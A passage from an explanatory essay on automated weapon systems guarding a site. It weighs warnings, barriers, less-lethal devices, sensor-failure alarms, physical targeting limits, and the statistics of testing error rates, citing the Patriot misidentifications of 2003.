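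Warnings and barriers reduce that risk by separating people who are lost or unrecognised from people determined to get in. Suppose that 2,920 unrecognised employees, 3,650 harmless strangers and one attacker approach the gate in a year. As in the earlier example, an order to stop works on 90 per cent of harmless people and 30 per cent of attackers. Of those who continue, a locked barrier stops 99 per cent of harmless people and half the attackers. Of those who get past the barrier, a non-lethal device such as an irritant spray stops 90 per cent of harmless people and half the attackers.

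| After this step | Harmless people still advancing per year | Attackers still advancing per year |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recognition | 6,570 | 1 |
| Order to stop | 657 | 0.7 |
| Locked barrier | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Non-lethal device | 0.7 | 0.18 |

These measures stop more than four in five attackers without a shot, but a person who gets past all of them is still nearly four times as likely to be harmless as hostile. The true odds are worse, because a fire crew like the one in the earlier example, which showed every suspicious cue, could also get past every measure. If ten such crews came each year, fewer than 2 per cent of those who got past would be attackers.

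Each step reduces security somewhat. A warning reveals the defences' location to an attacker. A barrier delays guards and ambulances as well as intruders, and one too close to the building gives no protection against a large car bomb. Non-lethal devices may fail against someone in thick clothing or a gas mask.

Less-lethal weapons can also kill. An irritant may be fatal to someone with severe asthma, and a person who falls after an electric shock may hit their head. If one use in 10,000 were fatal and the site sprayed all 2,920 unrecognised employees each year, it would kill about one person every three and a half years. Because the harm seems small, owners may also use such a weapon far more readily than a gun. It should therefore come after the order and the barrier, when few harmless people remain.

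### Alarms for failed sensors

When an identification sensor breaks, the system should alert the operators and disarm the weapon. This would prevent errors caused by faults the system can detect, such as a dead camera or a lost database connection. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends displaying when each sensor last sent new data and deciding in advance who may switch a system off.

A simple test can miss some faults, such as a dirty camera that still sends pictures. Counting recognition failures can catch these. If 2,000 employees arrive within an hour and the system normally fails to recognise one in 1,000, about two failures are expected. Ten or more would happen by chance only about once in 20,000 such hours, so a tenth failure is a good reason to suspect the camera. But the count protects people only if the weapon also holds fire on anyone the system doesn't recognise, because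 otherwise nine employees may already be dead by the tenth failure.

Attackers could exploit this safeguard by spraying paint on a lens or sending ten masked people to the gate. An attack by 20 strangers would also look much like a broken camera. The walk-past test described earlier can distinguish the two, since a working camera still recognises the guards. While the weapon is disarmed, the site needs enough guards and locked doors to manage without it, so it is unclear what the weapon adds.

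### Targets that cannot be people

The most complete protection is to prevent the weapon from aiming at people. A system that shoots down incoming mortar rounds needs no staff list, so it can't fire on an employee because of a scar, a surname or a late update. Limiting a weapon to sealed zones that are meant to be empty is less reliable, because patrols, defectors and rescue crews enter them.

A limit on target types works only if it doesn't depend on a classification that might be wrong. According to Brookings, the US Army's manual lets Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, but says they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule alone would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18 in 2003, because Patriot had classified both as missiles. If the Army no longer uses automatic mode, as the Congressional Research Service reports, this gap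 has closed.

Physical limits are harder to get wrong. If a steel stop keeps the barrel from pointing lower than 20 degrees above the horizon, the gun can't aim at anyone at the gate, even if the software misidentifies them. A minimum target speed of 100 metres a second would exclude every pedestrian and almost every road vehicle, though not a fast jet. With either limit, falling fragments could still hurt someone.

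Restricting the system to fast targets weakens security, because guards must deal with intruders on foot and slow targets get through. Many attack drones fly at less than 100 metres a second. Lowering the minimum speed would include them, but also light aircraft and helicopters with people on board.

### What a test can prove

Suppose a supplier claims that the system wrongly selects fewer than one friendly person in a million, and a test of *n* encounters produces no error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject a rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 per cent:

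(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000,000

The site could complete this test in about a year and ten days by running the system with the gun disconnected and recording whom it would have shot. A single error would raise the required number of trials to about 4.7 million. Even if the test found no errors, the true rate could still be almost three deaths a year. Showing a rate below one death a year would take about 8.8 million error-free trials, or three years.

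The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but errors cluster in particular people. If the software never recognises some people's faces, the site has effectively run 2,000 trials, not three million. By the same reasoning, a year without an error shows only that fewer than about three people in 2,000 have such faces. If the site then hires 200 people a year, the software could still fail to recognise as many as one new hire about every three years.

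A year of routine operation doesn't show how a system would respond to a chemical spill if no spill occurred. Small Wars Journal calls for tests with degraded sensors, outdated data and allied equipment, and for teams of testers who can block a system's deployment. These tests can find faults that routine operation would miss, but they can't establish an overall error rate, because nobody knows how often each emergency will happen or what an attacker will try.

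Testers can also check the guards who review alarms by mixing recordings of known employees in with the real alarms while the gun is disconnected. If a guard correctly refuses about 300 of these recordings in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the guard approves fewer than one false alarm in 100. But if the guard knows that the gun is disconnected, the test may be a poor predictor of what the guard would do in an attack.

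Any test result also applies only to conditions at the time of the test. The staff, their faces and their records keep changing afterwards, and the supplier may change the software too. If a new version arrives every three months, the site can collect only about 730,000 trials on each one. Even if none of them produced an error, the site could conclude only that the error rate is below about one in 243,000, which still allows for 12 deaths a year.
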